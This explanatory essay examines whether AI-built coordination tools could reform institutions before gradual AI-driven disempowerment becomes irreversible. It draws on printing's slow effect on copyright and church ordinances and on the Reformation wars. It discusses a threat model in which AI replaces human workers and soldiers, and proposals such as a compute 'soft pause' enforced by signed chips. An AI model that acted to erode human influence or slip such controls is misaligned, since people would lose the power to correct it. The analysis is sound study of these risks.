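# The objection that tools change institutions too slowly to prevent AI-driven disempowerment

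## The argument that tools work too slowly

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Some people who take this danger seriously hope that AI will also provide part of the remedy through better tools for reasoning, bargaining and collective decision-making, which societies could use to rebuild their institutions in time. An institution here means a lasting set of rules, with people or bodies that apply them, such as a court, a ballot law or a property right. The main objection is that earlier tools took decades or centuries to change institutions, often with wars along the way, and AI may not leave societies that much time.

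### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* and traced it through markets, culture and government. The mechanism is clearest in government. States depend on their people to pay taxes from their work and to serve as soldiers, police and clerks. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper treats this dependence as a main reason why states became responsive to their people, because a government that wanted a productive workforce and a willing army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. The dependence also restrains rulers directly. Soldiers can refuse an order, a mistreated police force can stand aside while others overthrow the government, and a population with no other means left can revolt.

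If AI systems did most of the work, their profits would supply most of the tax revenue, and the treasury would depend much less on whether ordinary people were educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and can keep the loyalty of elites and the army by paying them. Machines might also take over policing and war. In a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wrote that a dictator with robots instead of human troops would no longer need many people's cooperation to start a war or crush opponents at home (quoted in Nielsen 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). Surveillance also weakens revolt, since a state that can predict unrest can break up a protest before it gathers.

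No AI system has to rebel for any of this to happen, and elections may continue throughout, but the government faces fewer and fewer consequences for ignoring them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Duvenaud also expects that people without jobs will have time to protest and AI to help them do it, which would give a government that cannot function under constant protest a motive to restrict civil liberties. He does not think the worst outcome is certain, and grants that people might keep receiving a small share of the machines' output indefinitely.

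The process also becomes harder to reverse as it goes on. If a government supports displaced workers out of AI profits, those workers depend on the government for income, but it no longer depends on them for revenue. Eventually people can no longer win back lost influence by ordinary political or economic means. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", though they put no date on it. The history of oil states is one reason to think that the order of events matters. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so rules that bind a government before new revenue arrives may still bind it afterwards. People who hope to reform institutions with AI tools are therefore relying on the reforms taking effect before the AI revenue arrives.

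### Defensive acceleration and cheaper agreement

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the strategy of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, instead of speeding up or stopping all technology. Buterin proposed it in a 2023 essay, where the "d" could also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. He observes that where people can defend themselves easily, as in Switzerland, they have less need to hand power to a protector.

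In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, his January 2025 follow-up originally titled "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) explains why he wants all the parts together. He argues that spreading power without favouring defence leaves a world where attack is easy and somebody can pose as a guardian and never give up the role. In his view, centrally controlled defence makes the centre dangerous, and a general slowdown is unstable because whoever finds a plausible excuse to keep going pulls ahead.

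Much of the programme concerns air filters, vaccines and secure software, but the part relevant to institutions concerns judgement and agreement. Buterin's examples include Pol.is, a website that shows where members of a large group agree, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. AI could extend these into coordination tools, which are systems that help groups find agreements, negotiate, verify promises or decide together. Kulveit and colleagues have similar hopes for AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with a faster economy. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes AI agents that bargain on individuals' behalf.

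Millions of people cannot sit in one negotiation, so they elect representatives every few years, and officials write one rule for everybody. These proposals rest on the claim that if software could learn what each person wants, bargain with other people's software and report back, arrangements that used to take too much work or money to run would become practical. That would be tool-driven institutional change, meaning a change in institutions that a new tool made possible or much easier. Erdscribe summarizes a February 2026 post in which Buterin argues that limited human attention has held back mechanisms such as futarchy (choosing policies by betting on their results) and quadratic funding (a matching scheme that favours projects with many small donors), and that language models remove this limit.

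Deep funding, one of Buterin's own schemes, shows what this could look like. It aims to divide money among projects that build on one another, such as pieces of open-source software. Each juror answers a small random sample of questions about which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, instead of having to judge what a project is worth to humanity. Anyone can then enter an AI model that answers the remaining questions, and the final division gives weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. A little careful human judgement thus steers a very large number of decisions. But deep funding is an easy case, because it distributes money that donors have already chosen to give, whereas a court or legislature has to bind people who never agreed to take part.

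Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute who admired the 2023 essay, doubts that technology can do much of this work. He points out that voting, civil rights and suffrage were among the largest advances in history, and that they came from social ideas, which technology sometimes helped and sometimes hindered. If he is right, easier bargaining removes one obstacle to reform, but reformers still face the harder task of persuading people that a new rule is legitimate.

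### The objection in four premises

A critic can accept that coordination tools would work and still doubt that they would work soon enough. The full objection has four premises:

1. Tools changed institutions slowly in the past, over decades or centuries.
2. The change brought violent upheaval.
3. AI-driven disempowerment will reach a point of no return much sooner than that.
4. AI tools will not shorten the delay enough.

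The conclusion is that societies cannot rely on tools to keep people in control of their institutions. This is weaker than saying that the tools are useless, so a critic may want them built and still want societies to rely mainly on something else.

This form of the objection combines arguments from several authors. The closest to a standard statement is Buterin's January 2025 summary of the AI safety community's criticisms of his first essay. These critics told him that if the world had fifty years, everyone could concentrate on building beneficial things. But it might have only three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across intellectual work, and three more until superintelligence, which far exceeds them. They concluded that the world must also slow down harmful technologies, with regulation strong enough to anger powerful people. The three-year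 figures came from the critics, although BeInCrypto reported them as Buterin's own forecast. His range for superintelligence was five to fifty years.

That statement contains the third premise and implies the fourth, but it does not mention history or war. The critics' six years also refer to the time until superintelligence, which gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require. People could lose control of the state earlier, if more ordinary systems can already replace workers and soldiers, or later, if governments are slow to use what the laboratories build. Using the six-year figure in the present argument therefore treats the arrival of superintelligence as a stand-in for disempowerment.

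Others also hold the third premise. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both helped write the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan with four colleagues for developing superintelligence more slowly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to spread the development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year, so that society has time to prepare. Duvenaud argues that people must improve governance, forecasting and coordination before they lose power in practice. He still wants to try the tools, and thinks that too few researchers are designing institutions with language models as a new instrument.

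The best-known comparison for the two historical premises is printing, which the economist Samuel Hammond has linked to civil war. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more recent and more peaceful example of delay. It says that the need to invest in public education and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan, but only after two generations. Schooling is not a tool like a printing press, so the example supports the first premise only loosely. It does show that institutions can change slowly even when the state pays for the causes of the change.

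Some of Buterin's statements support the fourth premise and others count against it. Coinlive reports that in a debate with Beff Jezos, who advocates speeding up technology in general, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that computing power alone cannot speed up paths that take people's circumstances into account. In effect, he was saying that reform includes human-paced steps, such as an election cycle or the growth of trust, which take about as long however much AI labour is available.

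Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues against this view. It objects that the *AI 2027* scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This reply is strong for equipment but much weaker for institutions, because changing them can require a parliamentary majority and installing equipment does not. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline, and that getting everybody to use tools against manipulation would be very difficult. As a smaller target, he suggests that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and key people in companies to have good tools. That would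 be quicker, but it would improve the decisions of people who already hold power and do little for citizens who are losing it.

Proponents could also propose using AI to speed up institutional experiments. These experiments test a new rule or procedure, in simulation or among real people, and their results can change the design. Whether this defeats the fourth premise depends on how much of the delay comes from not knowing what works and how much comes from getting people to accept it.

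Premises 1, 3 and 4 make up an objection about delay, which needs all three to be true. Slow change in the past is a threat only if the deadline is near and AI has not made reform quick. Premise 2 is a separate objection about violence, which could hold even if there were plenty of time. It needs evidence that the new tools helped to cause the violence and that something similar would happen again. The two objections also call for different responses. Slowing AI down would address the delay but might do nothing to prevent violence. Speeding up reform could even make the violence worse, if the upheaval came from institutions changing faster than people could agree on replacements.

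Some doubts about d/acc fit neither heading. Nielsen's overall verdict is that strengthening governance is "not nearly sufficient". His reason is that some technologies may be easy to make, ruinous, and impossible to govern once the knowledge is out, a problem that more time would not remove.

### Comparing the lag with the window

The delay objection comes down to a comparison of two lengths of time. The institutional lag is the time from a tool's availability to working institutions that depend on it. The window is the time from the arrival of useful AI tools for reform to the point of no return. The window opens when AI first becomes useful for reform in general, and somebody still has to turn that ability into the particular tool a reform requires. The reform succeeds in time only if

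time to build the tool + time to adopt it + time to reform the institution < length of the window.

The lag is the sum of the second and third terms. To see why the terms need separate treatment, suppose a negotiating tool takes one year to build, people take three years to adopt it, and a legislature takes five more to give its results legal force. The reform would take nine years and miss the critics' six-year window by three. Making the building ten times faster with AI would only reduce the total to a little over eight years. Even without that speedup, the reform would finish a year early if the window were ten years.

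The sum is a simplification, because stages can overlap, as when a city council starts rewriting its rules while residents are still learning to use the tool, and because the total will differ from one institution to the next. It still helps locate the disagreement, which is over adoption and reform, the subject of the fourth premise. Hardly anyone disputes that AI can shorten the building stage.

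Reformers can also try to slow AI down. Buterin suggests a standing ability to impose a "soft pause" in an emergency, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would cover all such machines or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Buterin believes that a year of work in a wartime spirit can be worth a hundred years of complacent routine, which would make even a short pause useful against a lag of decades. He offers no measurement for that ratio, and it would have to apply to legislatures and courts as well as to engineers. He also regards the pause as a stopgap, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

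Forecasts about AI affect the comparison because they change the estimated window between the arrival of useful tools and the arrival of the danger. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and impact. Buterin accepts that his case is stronger if timelines are longer, and would rather see superintelligence in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. A later date helps reformers only if useful tools are not delayed by the same amount. If the tools and the danger both arrive ten years later, the window is as short as before, though societies have ten more years to prepare without the tools.

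## How long printing took to change institutions

In October 2026, Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley argued that Gutenberg's press took decades to spread across Europe and centuries to take root, which gave institutions time to consider and govern its effects, and that new technologies allow no such time. The dates support his claim about the past, but printing took either about 70 years or about 260 to change institutions, depending on which institution is measured.

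### From Gutenberg's press to the first copyright law

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Over the next fifty years, his apprentices and associates, and people they had trained, carried the technique to other cities. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counts 205 cities that had adopted the press by 1500, about 11 percent of the 1,811 in his records. By then the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, estimates that presses printed about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the following century.

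In 1517 Martin Luther, a lecturer at the university of Wittenberg, wrote theses attacking the Church's sale of indulgences, which were promises of less time in purgatory. Printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published them. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Before the theses, Wittenberg's printers had produced about eight books a year, all in Latin. Between 1517 and Luther's death in 1546 they averaged 91 a year, according to the historian Andrew Pettegree, whom Davis cites in *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption*.

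In 1522 Wittenberg's council passed the first church ordinance, a type of city law that moved schools, hospitals and poor relief from the Church to the secular government. Most of the German cities that adopted such laws had done so by 1545. Other changes took much longer. In 1605 Johann Carolus began publishing a weekly news-sheet in Strasbourg, which most historians regard as the first printed newspaper. In 1695 the English Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse, ending the rule that an official had to approve a book before it was printed. The first general copyright law, the Statute of Anne, took effect in 1710 and gave authors an exclusive right to their work for a limited term.

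| Event | Year | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses in about 205 cities | 1500 | 50 |
| Luther's theses | 1517 | 67 |
| First city church ordinance, in Wittenberg | 1522 | 72 |
| Ordinances in most of the cities that adopted them | 1545 | 95 |
| First printed weekly newspaper | 1605 | 155 |
| End of pre-publication licensing in England | 1695 | 245 |
| Statute of Anne | 1710 | 260 |

Both 72 and 260 years are defensible answers, because they measure different relationships between a tool and an institution. Copyright law, which took 260 years, would have little purpose without a cheap way of making copies. The ordinances, which took 72, had a fairly loose connection to printing. A city could in principle run a school or a poor fund without any printed paper, and the press mattered mainly because it spread the arguments for the ordinances. With no copyright law to stop them, printers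 all over Germany could reprint Luther's pamphlets as soon as they obtained a copy, so an earlier Statute of Anne might have delayed the ordinances.

Part of the delay to 1695 is the time England took to end licensing, a restriction that printing had itself provoked. Controls on the press began early. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) recounts that in 1515 Pope Leo X forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval. That was 65 years after Gutenberg and seven years before the first ordinance.

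The result depends as much on when the count starts as on when it ends. The early printing cities got their presses in 1476 on average, 46 years before Wittenberg's ordinance, and Luther's theses came five years before the ordinance. Most of the 72 years passed before anyone had used the press for a mass campaign against an institution, although Davis notes that critics had challenged papal supremacy almost constantly for two centuries before Luther.

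The safety critics Buterin answered allowed six years until superintelligence. If the count starts in 1450, no institution in the table comes close to meeting that deadline. If it starts in 1517, Wittenberg meets it, in five years, but many of the other cities do not, since it took 28 years for most of the eventual adopters to pass their laws. Starting in 1517 is a fair comparison only if reformers already know what they want to do with the tool.

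### Why economists measure the distance from Mainz

The chronology alone cannot show that printing caused any of these changes. Printers looked for a financial backer and steady customers, and were more likely to find them in large towns or university towns, so a city that prospered after acquiring a press might have prospered without one.

Dittmar, an economist, avoids this problem by using the secrecy of the craft. Durable type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to make it, and the first known printed instructions date from 1540. Printers who left Mainz had little reason to travel further once they found a place where they could make a living, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get an early press than distant ones.

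Suppose that distance from Mainz affected a city's later growth only by making an early press more or less likely. Any link between distance and growth must then run through the press, and dividing that link by the link between distance and presses gives the effect of a press. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. In Dittmar's sample of 410 cities, being about 2.7 times as far from Mainz (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) lowered the chance of having a press by 1500 by about 6 percentage points. It also lowered growth between 1500 and 1600 by about 0.03 log points, or 3 percent. The effect of a press is then roughly

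−0.03 ÷ −0.06 = 0.5 log points.

Using unrounded figures, Dittmar obtains 0.58 log points, which means that an early press made a city about 78 percent larger in 1600 than it would have been without one. A direct comparison of 495 cities gives 0.19 log points, or about 20 percent. This comparison adjusts for features such as size, ports and universities but does not use the instrument.

Several checks support the method. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth between 1400 and 1500, before the press could have had much effect, nor did it predict which cities had universities. When Dittmar measured distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29 and a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.15 log points.

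City growth gives some idea of when printing began to alter economic life, though it is not itself an institution. Cities with early presses did not grow significantly faster than others in the fifteenth century, but they clearly did in the sixteenth. Dittmar attributes much of this growth advantage to printed arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught people to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. He finds the largest gains in ports. His population figures are a century apart, so they don't show more precisely when the change began.

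Rubin, also an economist, applied the same instrument to religion, which is closer to the subject of institutions. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2018) treat the Reformation as an important case of institutional change. Towns that accepted it generally took away priests' privileges and then confiscated or destroyed the Church's property.

Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 raised the probability that a city was Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points for 1600. These estimates use distance from Mainz to correct for bias in where presses were located. Presses were common in large cities and in the seats of bishops, where the Church was strong and was also one of the printers' best customers. Without the correction, cities across Europe with a press by 1500 were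 slightly less likely to become Protestant than cities without one.

Rubin explains the decline by arguing that print mattered most when the movement first spread. Later, more cities acquired presses, rulers' politics mattered more, and the Catholic Church fought back. The early effect came largely through pamphlets of about eight pages, which preachers carried into towns and literate people read aloud to others. Books were expensive to transport, so a local printer who could reprint a pamphlet made a great difference. The 1530 result appears only 13 years after Luther's theses, but 80 years after Gutenberg's press.

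These large numbers depend heavily on the instrument. Without it, and with the same controls, Rubin finds an effect of only 9.4 points by 1560 and no clear effect by 1530. If being near Mainz helped Protestantism in some other way that his controls miss, the higher figures are too high. The two studies also disagree about whether a city's distance from Mainz was related to its growth. Rubin finds no such relationship for the sixteenth century in his sample, which covers only regions where some cities changed religion and others did not. This reassures him, because fast-growing cities might have been more open to new ideas. It is awkward for Dittmar, whose estimate depends on that relationship. The evidence that printing affected both growth and religion is better than the evidence about how large either effect was.

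### From Protestant cities to working institutions

A city could become Protestant without adopting new institutions. In Bautzen, the Catholic bishop signed a contract to share the cathedral, and the city became Protestant without passing an ordinance. *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2019) uses this variation to separate the effect of the laws from that of the religion. Of the 239 German-speaking cities in the study, 103 adopted a lasting ordinance.

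The ordinances made schooling compulsory and free for the poor, mainly to train administrators and clergy. They put medical care and poor relief under city officials, and set up inspections that included checks on whether teachers turned up. They also required cities to keep public and church money in an audited "common chest" to prevent theft. Citizens whom the ruling families had shut out of power pressed for these laws. In Augsburg, the council wanted to stay neutral in religion, but rioting artisans forced it to give way.

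To test whether the laws themselves made a difference, Dittmar and Meisenzahl needed a reason for adopting them that was unrelated to a city's prospects, and they used plague outbreaks. During an outbreak, the leading families often died or fled and civic order broke down, while the survivors had good reason to want public health care. Trading cities had more outbreaks over the long run, but which of them plague struck in a particular twenty-year period was largely chance. Each outbreak between 1500 and 1522 raised the probability that a city would adopt an ordinance by about 14 percentage points.

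In ordinary comparisons with controls, cities with ordinances were 24 to 37 percent larger in 1800 than cities without them. The plague method gives an estimate of 1.61 log points, which would make them about five times as large. That is hard to take literally, and the standard error is large, at 0.82. The smaller estimates are still evidence that the ordinances had lasting effects, and the adoption of Protestantism alone does not explain the difference.

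Plague changed city laws only after 1517. Earlier outbreaks had also discredited the people in charge, but according to Dittmar and Meisenzahl they did not change institutions, because nobody had yet worked out an alternative for citizens to demand. Printing helped supply one. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) studies cities with different numbers of printers. In an article for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Seabold report that Protestant ideas spread most where several firms were competing just before Luther's campaign. Those cities were also more likely to pass the new laws. An additional printer reduced local book prices by 25 percent, and competition encouraged firms to seek new kinds of material to sell. The effect of the press therefore depended on who owned the presses as well as how many cities had one.

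The institutional lag properly ends when an institution is working, not when a law is passed. People with administrative and teaching skills began moving to cities with ordinances almost at once. But until the 1540s these cities built new schools at about the same rate as other cities, although many of them could put schools in former Church buildings. Benefits for business took longer still, and during the sixteenth century reformers failed to change culture and private behaviour as they had hoped. Measured to when new schools were going up, rather than to the first ordinance, the lag is at least 90 years instead of 72.

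The spread of the laws then slowed sharply. War broke out between Protestant and Catholic princes in 1546, and cities had largely stopped adopting the laws by the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. The remaining cities would not necessarily have adopted them given more time, because the political opportunity had passed.

### Eisenstein and Johns on when print began to matter

Historians disagree about whether the press changed European thought quickly or only after people had learned to trust it. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that it transformed learning and religion early. Duffy explains in *The Unacknowledged Revolution* (2000), a review of the book, that Eisenstein pays particular attention to the years from 1460 to 1480, when presses went from rare to common.

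Much of Eisenstein's argument concerns what she calls typographical fixity. Scribes added errors each time they copied a text, but a printed edition gave readers in many places nearly identical pages and preserved them for later generations. Scholars could correct and extend a map or an astronomical table instead of searching for scattered fragments of older work. In a passage quoted by A Working Library, Eisenstein calls fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". In her account of religion, print instead let people silently support distant causes that had no advocate in their own parish.

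In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns rejected the idea that the printing press itself made texts fixed. He argued that printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts, according to a summary by Stallybrass, another historian of the book. *Printing practice done by the book*, a review of Johns in Times Higher Education, describes a trade full of piracy, unauthorized abridgement and plagiarism. Readers could not assume that a book contained what its author had written. In Johns's view, print became trustworthy slowly, as printers built reputations, booksellers' guilds enforced rules about who could publish what, and readers learned which names to rely on.

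The two historians argued the point again in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, Eisenstein in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* and Johns in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns has discredited Eisenstein's thesis, but he disagrees and believes printing's effects were even more revolutionary than she proposed.

If Eisenstein is right, much of the lag was the time presses took to spread, and important effects began within about thirty years. Faster distribution would then bring faster change, at least in learning. If Johns is right, spreading the presses was easier than creating the conventions that made printed matter dependable, which took generations. On his account it makes sense to count the lag as lasting into the seventeenth century, or even until the Statute of Anne, which settled in law one of the questions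 piracy had raised.

The dispute is less damaging to the short count than it might appear, because different uses of print required different amounts of trust. A pamphlet attacking the pope could start a riot even if the printer had garbled much of it, but a sailor using a printed chart, or a scholar building on other people's observations, needed the contents to be right. This may be why print helped to overturn old arrangements within a few years of Luther's theses, while some of the institutions that made it reliable took another two centuries to develop. Many coordination tools are more like the chart than the pamphlet, because someone who lets software negotiate for them has to believe that it will report their wishes accurately.

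### What slowed printing, and what would slow a new tool

Illiteracy was the most obvious obstacle. Davis gives an estimate that only 6 percent of the population could read between 1450 and 1500. Public readings and printed caricatures brought Luther's message to people who could not read, but they were poorly suited to long or technical texts. Illiteracy would be much less of an obstacle for a present-day tool, since far more people can read and software can talk to those who cannot. But people who read well may still struggle to understand what an AI negotiator has agreed to.

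The costs of equipment and transport held printing back. A complete set of equipment was worth between 4 and 10 years of a craftsman's wages, so most printers needed a backer. Dittmar cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain that cost 30 days of a skilled craftsman's wages to transport and insure. Cities without their own press therefore had limited access to print, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. An AI model may be expensive to train, but a city does not have to train its own, and a new tool can reach every connected city on the same day. The fifty years that presses took to reach 205 cities are therefore the least useful of printing's delays for estimating how long AI tools would need.

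Censorship had little to do with the early delay, because governments, the Church and the guilds left printers almost entirely alone for the first fifty years. Restrictions tightened later. In 1546 the Council of Trent banned the printing and sale of unapproved Bibles, and in England licensing lasted until 1695. Governments could restrict a present-day tool sooner. Princes had to deal with scattered workshops, but a government can block an online service or put pressure on the few companies that run the leading models. Models that people can download and run on their own machines would be harder to suppress, much as a pamphlet was harder to suppress after printers in several towns had reprinted it.

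Reformers before 1522 also had no model to copy. Once Wittenberg had passed its ordinance and set up its common chest, other cities could adapt the ordinance, and most of the cities that ever adopted such a law did so within 23 years. City laws later served as models for whole territories. Today's reformers can draw on centuries of constitutions, electoral systems and welfare laws, and AI can draft new proposals in large numbers. But reformers still have no model for some of the most ambitious ideas, such as AI delegates whose agreements would bind the people they represent.

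The oligarchies that ran many German cities resisted the ordinances even when pamphlets were cheap and they could copy another city's law, and citizens often had to force the change on them. A new tool would meet the same resistance wherever a reform takes power from the people who have to approve it.

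## Whether the wars after printing were the price of reform

The German oligarchs who resisted church ordinances mostly faced petitions and riots, but the Reformation also led to wars that killed millions of people. The objection's second premise treats such violence as part of the price of changing institutions with a new tool. People who hold it may mean that printing caused the wars, that it enlarged conflicts that existed anyway, or that war was the means by which Europeans made new institutions. Violence was strictly a price only in the last case, because only then was it necessary for the reform.

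### Three wars and printing's part in them

The German Peasants' War began at midsummer 1524 in Stühlingen, near the Black Forest, where a countess had made her serfs collect snail shells to use as thread bobbins. Peasants on other estates soon joined, and at its height the revolt involved well over a hundred thousand people. The historian Lyndal Roper, in *How the German Peasants’ War Exposed 16th-Century Europe’s Fragile Foundations*, estimates that the lords' armies killed between 70,000 and 100,000 peasants. That was perhaps 1 percent of the region's population. Most of these deaths occurred within about two months in 1525.

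Printing contributed to the German Peasants' War in two ways. Luther published a tract on Christian freedom in 1520, and serfs on monastery lands took freedom to include an end to serfdom. Lyndal Roper considers the war unthinkable without his ideas. Then, in the spring of 1525, somebody, probably the furrier Sebastian Lotzer, condensed hundreds of local complaints into the Twelve Articles, a list of demands about preachers, common land and landlords' dues. According to Malcolm Gaskill's review of Roper's book *Summer of Fire and Blood* in the London Review of Books, printers produced 25,000 copies, which gave scattered bands a common programme.

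But the revolt had begun more than six months before the Articles appeared. Gaskill also points out that English and French peasants had revolted in the fourteenth century, before Europe had a printing press, and that most communication in 1525 was still by word of mouth. The print run helps to explain how local quarrels became one movement, but not why they began.

The French Wars of Religion were eight civil wars between Catholics and Protestants from 1562 to 1598. Estimates of the deaths from violence, famine and disease range from two to four million. The Musée protestant's *The eight wars of religion in detail* puts France's population at about 18 million, so the deaths over those 36 years were equal to 11 to 22 percent of the population.

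In *Were the French Wars of Religion Really Wars of Religion?*, Benedict (2016) attributes the wars mainly to the appearance of a second church. From 1555 French Calvinists left the Catholic Church and founded illegal congregations, with much of the direction coming from Geneva. Henry II died in 1559 and left the throne to a series of young sons, and peace with Spain meant that a warrior nobility had no foreign battles to fight. In January 1562 the crown granted the Calvinists freedom of worship. Catholics responded with violence, and the Calvinists took up arms, using a military network attached to their churches. Foreign princes later sent troops to both sides, which prolonged the fighting.

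Printing plays a small part in this account. Benedict notes that French priests published defences of Catholicism in everyday language much earlier than priests in the Netherlands, and that this may have made ordinary Catholics more hostile. Dutch Calvinists smashed church images too, but their Catholic neighbours did not respond with comparable violence. The Netherlands still fought a long war against Spanish rule, so the contrast applies only to crowd violence and massacres.

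Andrew Pettegree gives print a larger role. He and his students searched 300 provincial French libraries for pamphlets and broadsheets, and Fordham University reported the findings he presented in a lecture there. Protestant publications outnumbered Catholic ones only in 1561 and 1562. After that, Catholic writers dominated, accusing Protestants of orgies and child sacrifice and comparing heresy to a diseased limb that needed amputation. Pettegree believes this campaign had helped wreck the crown's attempt at conciliation by 1563. French Catholics used print better than the Protestants did, whereas in Germany it had mainly served the reformers.

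*Education of the Laity and Advocacy of Violence in Print* (Racaut, 2010) gives a reason to be cautious about blaming print for the violence of the wars. Henry IV, who wanted to reconcile his subjects after the wars, blamed the worst excesses on radical preachers and pamphleteers, and historians have tended to repeat the charge. Racaut does not dismiss it altogether. He finds that printers were eager to meet public demand for polemic, and his *Hatred in Print* treats the Catholic effort to discredit Protestants as part of the reason the wars were so violent.

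The Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648) was a struggle over the political and religious order of the Holy Roman Empire, which covered modern Germany and much of the land around it. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, counts about 1.8 million dead soldiers and at least 3.2 million dead civilians. The Empire lost at least a fifth of its population, a higher proportion than in either world war. The population took around 60 years after the peace to recover, according to History Revealed's *Europe's Apocalypse*.

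Printing had been established in the Empire for more than 150 years when the Thirty Years War began in 1618, and it is not among the main causes of the war that historians now debate. *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, Wilson's review of research published around the 400th anniversary, describes arguments about the Empire's constitution, religion, dynastic rivalry and a widespread fear of war. Axel Gotthard thinks that by 1608 Catholics and Protestants had split into camps that could no longer communicate. Johannes Burkhardt replies that their leaders could still talk, and that accidents mattered, such as the death of Emperor Matthias in 1619 during efforts to calm a revolt in Bohemia. If war was still avoidable in 1618, it makes little sense to blame its five million deaths on the invention of the printing press around 1450.

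### Wars without presses and presses without wars

In 1415 a Church council burned Jan Hus, a Prague preacher who had attacked the sale of indulgences a century before Luther did. His followers in Bohemia fought a series of wars from 1419 to 1434 and defeated several crusades. The settlement of 1436 let Bohemian laypeople take communion wine, which the Church had reserved for priests. All of this happened before Gutenberg's press. Preachers, songs and handwritten texts were enough to spread a reform movement and sustain a religious war.

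The Hussite movement remained largely Bohemian, while Luther's reached much of northern Europe within a generation. This difference fits the view that printing made religious conflicts larger, although language and politics also helped confine the Hussites.

In East Asia, Chinese printers were making books from carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Koreans were casting metal type by the fourteenth. For centuries afterwards, neither country had a war between rival churches comparable to those in Europe, so printing alone was evidently not enough to cause one. But neither country had a single church with a legal monopoly on doctrine that printed attacks could have split, and the Korean court controlled much of the metal type. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether printing was likely to cause war where such a church existed.

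China later suffered a far deadlier war with a religious element, the Taiping Rebellion, which began around 1850 and in which 20 million or more people died. Its leader drew part of his creed from a printed Christian tract. But China had had printing for about a thousand years by then, and the rebellion also had roots in poverty and a weakened dynasty.

Within Germany, many cities changed their institutions without a war. Most of the cities that adopted church ordinances had done so by 1545, the year before war broke out between the Protestant princes and the emperor. Nuremberg's council held a public debate between Catholic and Lutheran clergy in March 1525 and then adopted the Reformation without a battle, while peasants were in revolt elsewhere in the Empire. These changes were not always calm. Artisans rioted in Augsburg, for example, but a riot that makes a council give way does much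 less harm than a war.

The war of 1546 also came after reform, not before it as the premise suggests. Emperor Charles V was attacking reforms that cities and princes had already made. He said in public that he was punishing two princes for breaking the peace, but Benedict recounts that he privately told his sister he wanted to roll back Protestantism. War did help secure the reforms, because a second round of fighting in 1552 pushed the emperor towards the Peace of Augsburg three years later, which gave Lutheran territories legal protection.

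France followed a similar course. The crown offered Protestants freedom of worship in January 1562, before the first civil war, and the Edict of Nantes again granted them rights of worship when the last war ended in 1598. The idea of legal toleration therefore came before the thirty-six years of fighting, but the wars may have persuaded enough people that the alternative was worse. They also left France with a king strong enough to enforce toleration, though his grandson revoked the edict in 1685.

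The best argument that war creates institutions concerns the state. Burkhardt calls the Thirty Years War a "state-building war" that helped turn a loose hierarchy of lords, princes and emperor into a Europe of sovereign states. He thinks the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 made that change irreversible. Yet the Holy Roman Empire kept functioning after the peace, with its own courts and assembly. The Peasants' War is an even weaker example. The historian Peter Marshall says that in one sense the rebels achieved none of their aims. After their defeat, reformers worked through rulers, and the lords made surviving peasants swear their feudal oaths again.

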